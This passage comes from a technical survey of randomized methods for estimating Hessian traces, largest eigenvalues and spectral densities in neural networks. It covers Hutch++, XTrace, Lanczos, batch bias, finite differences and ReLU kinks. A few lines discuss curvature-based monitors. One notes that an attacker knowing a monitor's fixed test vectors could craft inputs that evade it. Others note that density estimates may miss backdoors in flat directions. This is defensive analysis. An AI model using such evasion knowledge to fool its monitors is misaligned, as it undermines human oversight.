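The actual error in this case is much smaller than the guaranteed bound. After the algorithm removes the ten outliers, the bulk has a Frobenius norm of only 0.15, so one random vector estimates its trace with a standard deviation of 0.22. That is 1.4 percent of the total trace, compared with 1,490 percent for the plain estimator. The algorithm therefore easily handles cancellation between a few outliers and a very large number of tiny eigenvalues. It helps much less when a matrix has millions of positive and negative eigenvalues of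 similar size, because removing a few directions leaves the norm almost unchanged.

Woodruff, Zhang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Optimal Query Complexities for Dynamic Trace Estimation* that other algorithms share this difficulty with Hutch++. To guarantee an error of at most ε times the Frobenius norm for every square matrix, any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² matrix-vector products, even if it chooses each vector after seeing all earlier results. The plain Hutchinson estimator already achieves this rate. Epperly lists indefinite symmetric matrices among the open problems for the newer algorithms.

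A researcher can check which case applies without extra matrix-vector products. The third step already computes the remainder times each random vector, and the squared lengths of these products estimate the squared Frobenius norm of the remainder. If that norm is large compared with the estimated trace, the trace estimate is unreliable.

### XTrace and the positive semidefinite variant

Hutch++ uses some of its random vectors only to find directions and the others only to sample the remainder. Epperly, Tropp and Webber (2024) point out in *XTrace* that this wastes information, since any of the vectors could do either job. Averaging over every possible split would fix this but is impractical, because there are about 155 million ways to divide 30 vectors into 15 for each job.

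XTrace instead leaves out one vector at a time. With 44 products, it draws 22 random vectors. For each one, it uses the other 21 to find the dominant directions and the vector left out to estimate the trace of the remainder. It then averages the 22 estimates. It computes all of them from the same two batches of 22 products, one with the random vectors and one with perpendicular directions derived from them.

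The benefit depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. For a matrix with exponentially decreasing eigenvalues, Epperly, Tropp and Webber found that XTrace's error also fell exponentially with the number of products. In the worked example, XTrace only lowers the standard error from about 0.12 with Hutch++ to about 0.10, because the eigenvalues that remain after removing the outliers are all equal. *Two Variations on the XTrace Algorithm* (Hallman, 2025) reduces the variance further by averaging over random rotations of the test vectors. This needs no new products, because rotating the old product gives the product of A with the rotated vectors.

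The variant for positive semidefinite matrices, XNysTrace, builds its approximation of the dominant part from the first batch of products alone. For a matrix X of k random vectors, it uses the Nyström approximation,

AX(X'AX)⁺(AX)',

where ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. This takes k products to capture k directions, while Hutch++ and XTrace take 2k.

The Nyström approximation can be inaccurate for loss Hessians because its error depends on the sum of the eigenvalues left over, according to a bound in *Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (Matti, He and colleagues, 2025). In the worked example, this sum is 1,000, even though the square root of the sum of their squares is only 0.32. With 45 products, the approximation would leave roughly 30 percent of each outlier in the remainder, giving it a Frobenius norm of about 50. Hutch++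 would do far better on this matrix, even though it uses twice as many products per direction. XNysTrace is a good choice when the sum of the small eigenvalues is small.

XTrace and XNysTrace both estimate their error by applying the usual standard-error formula to the leave-one-out estimates. That formula assumes independent samples, but these estimates share nearly all their vectors, so the result indicates roughly how large the error is without giving a guaranteed bound.

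### Memory and measured gains

The plain estimator can discard each random vector after using it, but Hutch++ has to keep all columns of Q in memory because it subtracts each of those directions from every new vector. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one vector of 32-bit numbers takes 28 GB. The 15 columns in the 45-product example would therefore take 420 GB, and the 22 that XTrace needs would take 616 GB. This makes memory an obstacle for parameter curvature in large models. It isn't an obstacle for input curvature, since 15 columns take less than 1 MB for the input Hessian of a small color image with 12,288 values.

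In *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) used Hutch++ to train generative models that need the trace of a Jacobian at many successive steps. Training took about ten times as long with the full algorithm at each of 100 steps as with the plain estimator. Because the Jacobian changes little from one step to the next, they recomputed Q only every ten steps, which saved much of the time without significantly reducing quality.

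The resulting models improved modestly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average code length of a test image fell from 2.96 to 2.93 bits per dimension. For the task of filling in missing medical measurements with 10 percent of the data hidden, the typical error fell from 0.62 to 0.54. These figures measure the quality of the trained models rather than the accuracy of the trace estimates. The theory that Liu and colleagues cite also assumes a positive semidefinite matrix, and a generative model's Jacobian may not be positive semidefinite.

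In *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, Hazelden (2025) compared estimates of the neural tangent kernel's trace with the exact value. This kernel is the matrix JJ', where J is the Jacobian of a network's outputs or activations with respect to its parameters. It is positive semidefinite, and its trace is the squared Frobenius norm of J. For a network with 64,704 parameters and 3,200 output values, computing the exact trace took 3,200 products and 1.96 seconds. Hutch++ reached a relative error below one in a million with about 600 products, in 0.06 seconds.

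For rough estimates with fewer than 100 samples, a simpler method gave the best accuracy for its running time. It averages the squared lengths of J'v for random vectors v, so it needs only backward passes, whereas each product with JJ' needs a backward and a forward pass. In a recurrent network with 48,000 activations, Hazelden used the corresponding forward-pass method to get within 1 percent of the trace in under 0.1 seconds, while the exact computation took 26 minutes. Hutch++ was fastest only for errors below about 0.2 percent.

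### Comparing two matrices with the same test vectors

A detector usually needs to know which of two matrices has the larger trace, and it can answer that question without an accurate estimate of either. If it uses the same random vector z for both matrices, the difference between the two estimates is

z'Az − z'Bz = z'(A − B)z.

Using the same random vectors for both matrices gives a Hutchinson estimate of the trace of A − B. For symmetric matrices and vectors with normal entries, its variance is 2‖A − B‖_F², where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. With separate vectors for each matrix, the variance is 2‖A‖_F² + 2‖B‖_F². Meyer and Avron (2025), in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation*, note that 2‖A‖_F² is only an upper bound on the variance for asymmetric matrices, which include most Jacobians, so the same holds for A − B.

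If each of the ten outliers in the worked example grows from 50 to 51 and nothing else changes, the trace rises by 10. With a separate vector for each matrix, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 319, which hides the change. Using one shared vector for both matrices reduces the standard deviation to 4.5. Reaching 4.5 with separate vectors would take about 5,100 vectors for each matrix.

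This gain requires the two matrices to have similar dominant directions. Expanding the square gives

‖A − B‖_F² = ‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F² − 2tr(AB).

If the outlier directions of B are perpendicular to those of A, tr(AB) is close to zero and sharing vectors doesn't help. Sharing is likely to help when comparing two checkpoints from the same training run, but unlikely to when comparing two models trained from different random starting points, because the two models' parameters don't correspond to each other. When A and B are positive semidefinite, tr(AB) is never negative, so sharing vectors with normal entries can't make the comparison worse.

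Sharing random vectors across inputs does have a drawback when a detector averages over many inputs. The random errors of a thousand inputs largely cancel in the average if each input has its own vectors, but an unlucky draw of shared vectors can make all thousand estimates too high or all too low. The ranking of the inputs may still be right, but a fixed alarm threshold set with an earlier draw may no longer be suitable.

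Two results from 2025 show that a single set of vectors can serve many matrices. In *Stochastic Trace Optimization of Parameter Dependent Matrices Based on Statistical Learning Theory*, Saibaba and Ipsen (2025) prove that for random signs, the number of vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of matrices. By their bound, keeping the error below 75 with 95 percent confidence takes about 150 vectors for one matrix like the worked example, about 430 for a thousand such matrices at once, and about 720 for a million. For matrices that vary continuously with a parameter, Matti and colleagues find that reusing the vectors across all parameter values does not worsen the error rates.

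Saibaba and Ipsen's guarantee for a finite family assumes that the matrices do not depend on the random draw. An attacker who knew a monitor's fixed vectors could search for an input whose curvature looks normal along those vectors. Keeping the vectors secret or replacing them regularly would make this harder.

### Following a Hessian during training

During training, the Hessian changes at every step, and a monitor needs a new trace estimate each time. Dharangutte and Musco (2021), in *Dynamic Trace Estimation*, reuse the previous estimate and estimate only how much the trace has changed. They multiply the old and new Hessians by the same random vectors, which gives an accurate estimate of the difference if the change is small. Each vector requires two Hessian-vector products, and the monitor has to keep the old weights.

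Simply adding up the estimated changes fails over time because the errors accumulate. After 100 steps of similar size, the accumulated error is typically ten times that of a single step. The algorithm, called DeltaShift, therefore shrinks the old estimate slightly before each update. With a damping factor γ between 0 and 1, the new estimate is

tⱼ = (1 − γ)tⱼ₋₁ + (estimated trace of Aⱼ − (1 − γ)Aⱼ₋₁).

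The expected value is still the true trace, but each step also shrinks the old errors. The algorithm can choose γ using the products it has already computed. If the Hessian changes by at most a fraction α of its Frobenius norm per step, the number of products per step falls from order 1/ε² to order α/ε², excluding those needed for the first estimate. Woodruff and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible for errors measured against the Frobenius norm. They also give a faster method for when the absolute eigenvalues of each change have a small sum.

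Dharangutte and Musco tested DeltaShift on an image classifier with 269,722 parameters over 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Its average relative error for the Hessian trace was 1.7 percent in one set of runs and 1.5 percent in another, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 percent when starting afresh each time. Adding up changes without damping gave larger errors of 3.7 and 5.0 percent. Computing the exact trace was infeasible, so they measured these errors against a plain estimate that used more vectors.

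They attribute the small gain to how much the Hessian changed between epochs. Measuring more often would make each change smaller but require more products over the whole run. An abrupt change in the Hessian, which a monitor for failing runs is meant to detect, makes α large and removes most of the advantage at that step.

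## How far can estimates of the largest eigenvalue and the full spectrum be trusted?

A Hutchinson estimate of the trace can be too high or too low, and averaging over more test vectors makes it more accurate. The standard estimates of the largest eigenvalue are too low until they converge. Multiplying the same vector by the matrix more times improves these estimates more than drawing new vectors does.

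### Power iteration

The simplest method, power iteration, starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value eventually dominates. The estimate of that eigenvalue is v'Hv, where v is the current vector.

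The worked example has 10 million parameters, with ten outlier eigenvalues of 50 and a bulk of eigenvalues at 0.0001. A random unit vector gives an estimate of about 0.00015 for the largest eigenvalue, because only a millionth of the vector's squared length lies in the outlier directions. After one multiplication by the matrix, all but about four millionths of the squared length lies in those directions, and the estimate is 49.9998.

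Closely spaced eigenvalues slow the method down. Suppose the same Hessian also has one eigenvalue of 55. If every outlier direction starts with an equal share of the vector, the estimate is 50.5 after one multiplication, 52.0 after ten and 54.1 after twenty. A program that stops once successive estimates differ by less than 0.5 percent would stop after two multiplications and report 50.6, which is 8 percent too low.

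Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, regardless of sign. On the two-variable example Hessian, whose eigenvalues are 0.46 and −1.67, it converges to −1.67. For this reason, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods for language models, uses the Lanczos method instead.

### The Lanczos method

Power iteration keeps only its latest vector. The Lanczos method searches all combinations of the vectors it has produced for the one with the greatest curvature:

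1. It draws a random vector q₁ of length 1, computes Hq₁ and records α₁ = q₁'Hq₁.
2. It subtracts from Hq₁ the part that lies along q₁, records the length of the remainder as β₁, and divides by that length to get q₂.
3. It treats q₂ and every later vector the same way. Because H is symmetric, each new product overlaps only with the two latest vectors and the next one, so the method can discard older ones.
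4. After k products, it places the α values on the diagonal of a k-by-k matrix T and the β values next to the diagonal. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of T are its estimates for H.

On the two-variable Hessian, starting from the direction (1, 1), the first step gives α₁ = 0.395, below the true largest eigenvalue of 0.46. The second step gives β₁ = 0.355 and α₂ = −1.605, and the eigenvalues of T then equal those of H. For the large Hessian with outliers of 50 and 55, three Hessian-vector products give 55 up to rounding error, because it has only three distinct eigenvalues. *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) notes that practitioners still often use power iteration, probably because it is simpler to program.

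Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved convergence rates for both methods in 1992. Let γ be the relative gap, meaning the difference between the two largest eigenvalues divided by the largest. According to *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), the expected relative error after q steps on a positive semidefinite matrix with n rows is at most

1.254 √n γ exp(−qγ) for power iteration, and

2.589 √n exp(−2(q − 1)√γ) for the Lanczos method.

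For a matrix with 10 million rows and a gap of 10 percent, these bounds guarantee an expected error below 1 percent after 106 steps of power iteration or 23 steps of Lanczos. With a gap of 1 percent, power iteration needs 829 steps and Lanczos needs 70 for the same guarantee.

The factor √n appears because a random vector has, on average, only 1/n of its squared length along the top eigenvector. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so offsetting this factor takes a number of steps proportional to log n. Going from 10 million parameters to 7 billion adds only five Lanczos steps when the gap is 10 percent. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski suspected that a similar logarithmic factor in another of their bounds was unnecessary, since it did not appear in their experiments. In *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, Urschel (2020) proved lower bounds and ran experiments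 indicating that the worst-case error does depend on n.

The gap is usually unknown, but a small gap matters less than these formulas suggest. If the second eigenvalue is within 1 percent of the first, either one is an acceptable estimate of the largest eigenvalue, although the method may not identify the right eigenvector. Urschel quotes a bound that doesn't involve the gap. After m Lanczos steps, the relative error exceeds ε with probability at most 1.648 √n exp(−√ε(2m − 1)).

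| Relative error, with 99% confidence | Lanczos steps, 10 million rows | Lanczos steps, 7 billion rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 38 |
| 1% | 67 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 209 | 261 |

Estimates of the largest eigenvalue can converge much faster when the Hessian has dominant outliers, as the three-step example shows. Negative eigenvalues weaken the guarantee, because the error is then relative to the whole range of eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues run from −50 to 1, an error of 1 percent of the range is 0.51, or about half of the largest eigenvalue.

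### Why an unfinished run gives too low a value

For any vector v of length 1, v'Hv is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of v along the eigenvectors, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) applies the same argument to the Lanczos method, whose estimate equals v'Hv for the best vector it has found. If the estimate is 180, then apart from rounding error the largest eigenvalue is at least 180, but it could be larger by any amount.

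For a monitor that warns of unstable training, this error leads to missed alarms. If the true eigenvalue is 200, an estimate of 180 raises the apparent learning-rate limit from 0.01 to 0.0111, so a rate of 0.0105 would look safe. Averaging the estimates from several runs doesn't remove the error, since all of them are too low. The largest estimate is always at least as close to the truth as the average.

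Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they have converged. Garza-Vargas and Kulkarni (2019), in *The Lanczos Algorithm Under Few Iterations*, prove that for an n × n matrix, when the number of steps is below a multiple of log n that depends on how the eigenvalues are spread, the output hardly depends on the random starting vector and the method almost always misses outliers. They tested a matrix with 2,000 eigenvalues evenly spaced between 0 and 1, plus one at 1.1. In 200 runs of five steps, the results clustered tightly but usually missed the outlier, so an error bar based on their scatter would have been too small. With ten steps, the method had a decent chance of finding the outlier.

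### Estimating the whole distribution of eigenvalues

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same small matrix T to estimate how all the eigenvalues are distributed. A random test vector of length 1 gives each eigenvalue a weight equal to the square of the vector's component along the corresponding eigenvector. The weights add up to 1, and each averages 1/n over random draws, so the weighted distribution is correct on average.

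On the two-variable Hessian, the direction (1, 1) puts 97 percent of the weight on the eigenvalue 0.46 and 3 percent on the eigenvalue −1.67. The direction (1, −1) does the reverse, and averaging the two gives the correct 50 percent each. A large matrix needs far less averaging, because each part of the spectrum usually contains many eigenvalues whose random weights even out. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) derive the exact distribution of the weight that a group of eigenvalues receives in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*. For half of the eigenvalues of a matrix with 10 million rows, the weight from one vector averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. For ten outliers, it averages one millionth of the total, with a standard deviation equal to 45 percent of that average.

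Computing all 10 million weights is infeasible, so the method summarizes them with a smaller set of weighted points. After k Lanczos steps, the eigenvalues of T give the positions of k points, and the squared first entries of its eigenvectors give their weights. For every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1, the weighted average over these points equals the average over the full weighted distribution. Researchers often replace each point with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density.

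The number of steps therefore sets the resolution, while more test vectors reduce the random error in the weights. In tests on Hessians and related matrices, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) found that one random vector was enough and that the number of steps was always the main limit for a fixed number of products.

Theory also supports using a single vector, at least when error is measured by the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is weight times distance moved. For a matrix with 10 million rows, Chen and colleagues' bound guarantees with 99 percent probability that one vector and 1,201 steps give a Wasserstein distance below 1 percent of the range of eigenvalues. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) also states that one vector can be enough, with the number of matrix-vector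 products inversely proportional to the error.

The Wasserstein distance is barely affected by outliers. In the worked example, moving all ten outliers from 50 to zero shifts one millionth of the spectrum's weight across the full range, so the distance is one millionth of the range. An estimate that misses every outlier could therefore still meet the 1 percent guarantee. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) warns that this distance may be unsuitable when one region of the spectrum needs much higher precision than the rest, and Epperly and colleagues caution against relying on a single vector when a different measure of error matters.

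In practice, the method estimates outliers more accurately than this guarantee requires, because the Lanczos steps find well-separated extreme eigenvalues early. Epperly and colleagues describe this as implicit deflation, where deflation means removing large eigenvalues before estimating the rest. *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation* (2024) analyzes this implicit form. Counting outliers is harder than locating them. If ten eigenvalues all equal 50, a run from one vector shows a single point at 50. Multiplying that point's weight by n estimates the number of eigenvalues there, with a standard deviation of 4.5 for one vector and 1.4 for ten.

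### Rounding and duplicate eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, each Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones. On a computer, rounding errors slowly reintroduce directions that the method has already covered, typically after an extreme eigenvalue has converged. The method then finds that eigenvalue again, so T has several nearly identical eigenvalues where H has only one. Counting outliers from the eigenvalues of T will therefore give too many.

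The density estimate is less affected, because the copies' weights add up to roughly the weight of the single eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues cite both practical experience and earlier theory to explain why the method still works without correction. The standard correction, full reorthogonalization, subtracts from each new vector its overlap with every earlier one, so all the vectors must be stored. At 32-bit precision, 90 vectors take 3.6 GB for a model with 10 million parameters and about 2.5 TB for one with 7 billion.

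*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) omitted this correction when estimating the spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. It used only ten steps and found no obvious rounding artifacts. The estimate includes very large negative eigenvalues. Apart from rounding error, Lanczos estimates stay within the range of the true eigenvalues, so the Hessian on that text must have eigenvalues at least as negative. But ten steps produce at most ten points for 120 billion eigenvalues, so the estimate gives little information about how the rest are distributed and could have missed other outliers.

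### Checks on neural networks

*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) provides the most direct test of accuracy. It computed every Hessian eigenvalue for a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters and compared the exact density with an estimate from ten random vectors and 90 Lanczos steps with full reorthogonalization. Both densities were smoothed with Gaussians of variance 0.00001. The total area between the two smoothed curves was 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. For a single random vector, 80 steps reproduced that vector's exact weighted density to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

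This is very accurate for a picture of the whole spectrum, but an area of 0.0012 means that 0.06 percent of the weight is in the wrong place, equivalent to about ten of the 15,910 eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues then applied the method to much larger image networks. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, processing one test vector took about half as long as training the network.

Yao and colleagues, who released the PyHessian package later that year, did not compare its output with an exact spectrum, but some of the differences they measured were large. When they removed batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, from a 32-layer network, the peak Hessian trace rose from about 2,000 to 10,000.

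Researchers now use these methods on language models. *Learning Rate Matters* adapts code from PyHessian and runs up to 100 Lanczos steps with a tolerance of 0.5 percent. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training models with low-precision weights, estimates spectra from the loss on 200,000 tokens of text. Computing exact spectra is infeasible for models of this size, so confidence in the results rests on theory and on checks with small networks.

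### Anomalies too small for a density plot

Suppose an anomaly changes the curvature along 100 bulk directions of a network with 10 million parameters. These directions make up 0.001% of the spectral density, so a density estimate can be accurate by the usual standards and still not show the anomaly. This matters if backdoors occupy flat directions.

Adding test vectors reduces the error slowly. If the anomaly moves 100 eigenvalues from the lower half of the bulk to the upper half, the weight of the upper half rises by 0.001 percentage points, while the estimate from one vector has a standard deviation of 0.022 points. Reducing the standard error to half that change takes about 2,000 vectors, or 180,000 matrix-vector products at 90 steps per vector, even if the Lanczos steps separate the two halves perfectly. Rigorous bounds are looser still. For ResNet-20, an image network with about 270,000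 parameters, Chen and colleagues could establish with 99 percent confidence only that roughly 94 to 99 percent of the eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range that spans more than 13,000 eigenvalues.

The anomaly is easier to find if its eigenvalues move well away from the others. A hundred eigenvalues at 1, between the bulk and the outliers, would form a small separate peak, visible on a logarithmic scale given enough Lanczos steps. The starting vector also matters, because Lanczos gives more weight to the directions in which that vector is large. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* runs Lanczos from the gradient as well as from a random vector. An investigator could start from the gradient on a suspicious input, but would need to have such an input first.

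The table shows how five changes to the worked example would affect the exact value of each summary. In the first row, the new eigenvalue replaces one from the bulk.

| Change to the Hessian | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue | Share of density that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new eigenvalue of 60 | +4% | +7% | +20% | 0.00001% |
| 100 bulk eigenvalues rise to 1 | +7% | +0.2% | None | 0.001% |
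| 100 bulk eigenvalues double to 0.0002 | +0.0007% | Almost none | None | 0.001% |
| All bulk eigenvalues double to 0.0002 | +67% | +0.0006% | None | Nearly 100% |
| Same eigenvalues, different directions | None | None | None | None |

The largest eigenvalue best indicates a single new sharp direction, and the trace best indicates a small change spread over the whole bulk. A smoothed density can miss the change in the fourth row, even though nearly all of the density shifts, because the bell curves that Ghorbani and colleagues used have a standard deviation of 0.003, about thirty times the shift. None of the four summaries can detect the change in the last row, even if computed exactly, because eigenvalues contain no information about which weights a direction involves or what the network does when those weights change.

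## Which errors remain however many random vectors are used?

Averaging over more random vectors brings an estimate closer to the exact value for the matrix that the program multiplies them by. That matrix can differ from the one the researcher means to study. For example, it may describe a small batch instead of the full data, or leave out part of the curvature.

### Sampling the data

A training loss is an average over all the training data, but researchers usually compute its curvature on a small random batch. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, split the variance of a trace estimate accordingly. Let V₁ be the variance that a single test vector causes on a given batch, averaged over batches, and let V₂ be the variance of the exact trace from one batch to another. An estimate from one batch and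 K vectors then has variance

V₁/K + V₂.

More vectors shrink only the first term. The two terms are equal at the break-even count

K* = V₁/V₂ = 2E[F² − D] / Var(T),

where F, D and T are the Frobenius norm, the sum of squared diagonal entries and the trace for the Hessian of a random batch. For layers of the image networks ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with 128 images per batch, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh report values of about 5 to 10, which they credit to a companion preprint. They use ten vectors in a monitor that looks for networks memorizing wrong labels.

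They describe the benefit of going beyond K* as negligible. This slightly overstates the case, since going from K* to unlimited vectors would still cut the standard error by 29 percent. But drawing a new batch for each vector helps far more, because it averages out both kinds of error. The table gives the variance as a multiple of V₂ when K* is 10.

| Matrix-vector products | Same batch for all vectors | New batch for each vector |
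|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Each new batch also requires a new gradient. K* depends on the batch size. Making batches ten times as large reduces the variance V₂ to about a tenth, so if V₁ stays the same, K* rises to between 50 and 100.

Batches cause a worse problem for norms and eigenvalues. Suppose the data consist of two batches. The loss on the first has a curvature of 10 along one weight and 0 along another, and the loss on the second has the reverse. The full loss has a curvature of 5 along both weights. The trace is 10 in all three cases, but the largest eigenvalue is 10 on each batch and 5 on the full data, and the squared Frobenius norm is 100 on each batch and 50 on the full data. Averaging the results from the two batches doesn't help, because both are too high.

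In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a trained image classifier. They found the 100 directions of greatest curvature for a batch of 512 images, then measured curvature along the same directions on the full training data. The batch values were roughly ten times too high. The bias was smaller with 2,048 images. Different batches had very similar eigenvalues but different directions of greatest curvature, so repeating the measurement on a new batch would give nearly the same inflated number.

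To correct this, they find the directions on one batch and measure the curvature along them on another. For the largest eigenvalue, the result is, on average, no higher than the true value, because the first batch's sharpest direction is usually not the sharpest for the full data. A converged single-batch estimate is, on average, no lower than the true value, so the two estimates together give a range.

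A score for one input to a finished model normally avoids this source of error, since the loss depends on that input alone.

### Finite differences

Some researchers, including those who studied the input curvature of memorized images, replace the second differentiation with a difference between two gradients g:

Hz ≈ (g(x + hz) − g(x)) / h.

The result depends on the step size h. The function eˣ has a second derivative of exactly 1 at x = 0, and its gradient there is also 1. If the computer stores the gradient in 32-bit precision, numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, and the formula gives these estimates:

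| Step h | Estimated second derivative | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.718 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 1.052 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0002 | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 0.954 | 5% |
| 0.00000001 | 0 | 100% |

The estimate averages the curvature over an interval if the step h is large, but if h is tiny, the two gradients agree in almost every digit, so their difference is mostly rounding error. At the smallest step, the gradients are identical. If u is the largest rounding error, here about 0.00000006, the total error is at most about h/2 + u/h. This bound is smallest at h = √(2u), or about 0.0003.

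For other functions, the best step depends on the size of the gradient and on the third derivative, which both vary between inputs. A fixed step can therefore be accurate for normal inputs and inaccurate for anomalous ones, or the reverse. The best step also depends on the dimension, because a random-sign vector with n entries has length √n. For a color image with 12,288 values, a step of h = 0.001 moves the image a distance of 0.11.

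Averaging over vectors removes part of the error that a large step causes in a trace estimate. The leading error term averages to zero because it changes sign when z does, and z and −z are equally likely. The next term, proportional to h², remains. Using the gradients at x + hz and x − hz cancels the leading term for each vector but requires an extra gradient. In the example with h = 0.1, this reduces the error from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. Averaging does not remove the effect of rounding on norm estimates, because squaring turns random rounding errors into a positive bias.

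A large step can be appropriate. DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text, compares a passage with rewritten versions of it, so its score reflects a neighborhood of the passage rather than the curvature at one point.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which is max(0, x). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, but its second derivative is zero on both sides, and automatic differentiation returns zero at the kink too. At x = −0.1, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so an approximation based on them predicts no change for a step of 0.3, but the function rises from 0 to 0.2.

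Averaging over data turns many kinks into smooth curvature that automatic differentiation misses. Suppose a loss is the average of max(0, w − b) over a very large number of inputs, whose values of b are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For w in that range, the average is approximately (w + 1)²/4, which has a second derivative of 0.5. Automatic differentiation returns 0 because it averages the second derivatives of the individual terms, each of which it computes as 0. Using more random vectors does not correct this error.

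*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) derives a formula for this missing curvature in small ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs. The eigenvalues of the missing curvature ranged from −0.95 to 0.07 in the networks tested, so the computed Hessian can overstate curvature as well as understate it.

Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024) argue in *Curvature in the Looking-Glass* that the Hessian can therefore misstate the expected change in the loss. They randomly shifted every weight of a ResNet-18 up or down by 0.002, measured the squared change in the gradient, and repeated this with a step twice as long. If the change comes from a constant Hessian, doubling the step quadruples the squared change. If it comes from kinks, the squared change only doubles, because the number of kinks crossed is proportional to the step and their effects point in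 unrelated directions. Over 40 epochs of training, most of the network fell between these two cases. Only the final layers, which no ReLU follows, showed the fourfold growth.

As the step gets shorter, the contribution from kinks shrinks more slowly than the Hessian's, so kinks matter relatively more until the step is too short to cross any in the batch. Under simplifying assumptions, Duersch and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected rise in loss in which the contribution from kinks grows with the 3/2 power of the step length, whereas a Hessian's contribution grows with the square.

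Finite differences can pick up kinks that automatic differentiation misses. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) points out that a step across a ReLU boundary can give a nonzero second difference where the Hessian is zero. So two correct programs for measuring input curvature can give different results for the same ReLU network.

Low input curvature may also mean only that a ReLU classifier is confident. Such classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that if all earlier layers are linear or ReLU, the curvature comes only from the softmax loss, and the rank of the input Hessian is at most the number of classes. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to either output is q(1 − q), where q is the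 predicted probability of either class. It falls from 0.25 when q is 0.5 to about 0.001 when q is 0.999.

Smooth activation functions such as GELU have a usable second derivative, so they restore the curvature that is missing with ReLU. However, *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) shows that as a smooth function approaches ReLU, its second derivative becomes a tall, narrow spike. Few inputs then produce any curvature from the second derivative, but those few produce a lot, so a small batch estimates this curvature poorly.

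### Mistakes in the implementation

Convolutional and recurrent layers use the same weights many times. If a program treats each use as a separate weight, it omits the second derivatives that link different uses. The tiny network from earlier has loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At weights (1, 1), all four entries of its Hessian are 1, so the trace is 2. If w₁ and w₂ are a single shared weight w, the loss is ½(w² − 1)², and its second derivative at w = 1 is 4, the sum of all four entries. Treating the uses as separate gives only the diagonal sum of 2. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh show that the error can have either sign, and that differentiating the gradient with respect to the shared weight avoids it.

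A network with batch normalization computes different functions, with different Hessians, in training and evaluation modes. In training mode, batch normalization rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages. Doubling the weights just before a normalization layer leaves the loss unchanged in training mode but divides the curvature along those weights by four, whereas in evaluation mode it generally changes the loss. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh use evaluation mode in their monitor. Either choice can be reasonable, but an alarm threshold set in one mode may not suit the other. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, adds another source of noise unless the researcher disables it.

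Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is usually harmless when a program uses automatic differentiation. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) tested this on ResNet-18 and found that a part of the Hessian that should have been exactly zero was about one millionth the size of the rest (*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*).

The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has a relative rounding error of up to 0.4 percent. If outliers contribute 500 to a trace and the bulk contributes −485, the trace is 15, and a 0.4 percent error in the 500 changes it by 2, or 13 percent. Sums can fail more badly, because a running total in bfloat16 stops growing at 256 if the computer keeps adding 1 to it. Rounding affects finite differences most, and in the eˣ example the error could reach about 9 percent even with the best step.

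### What substitutes for the Hessian leave out

Some methods replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to handle. The chain rule splits the parameter Hessian into two parts,

H = J'CJ + R,

where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and C contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. R contains the second derivatives of the outputs themselves, each multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps J'CJ and drops R.

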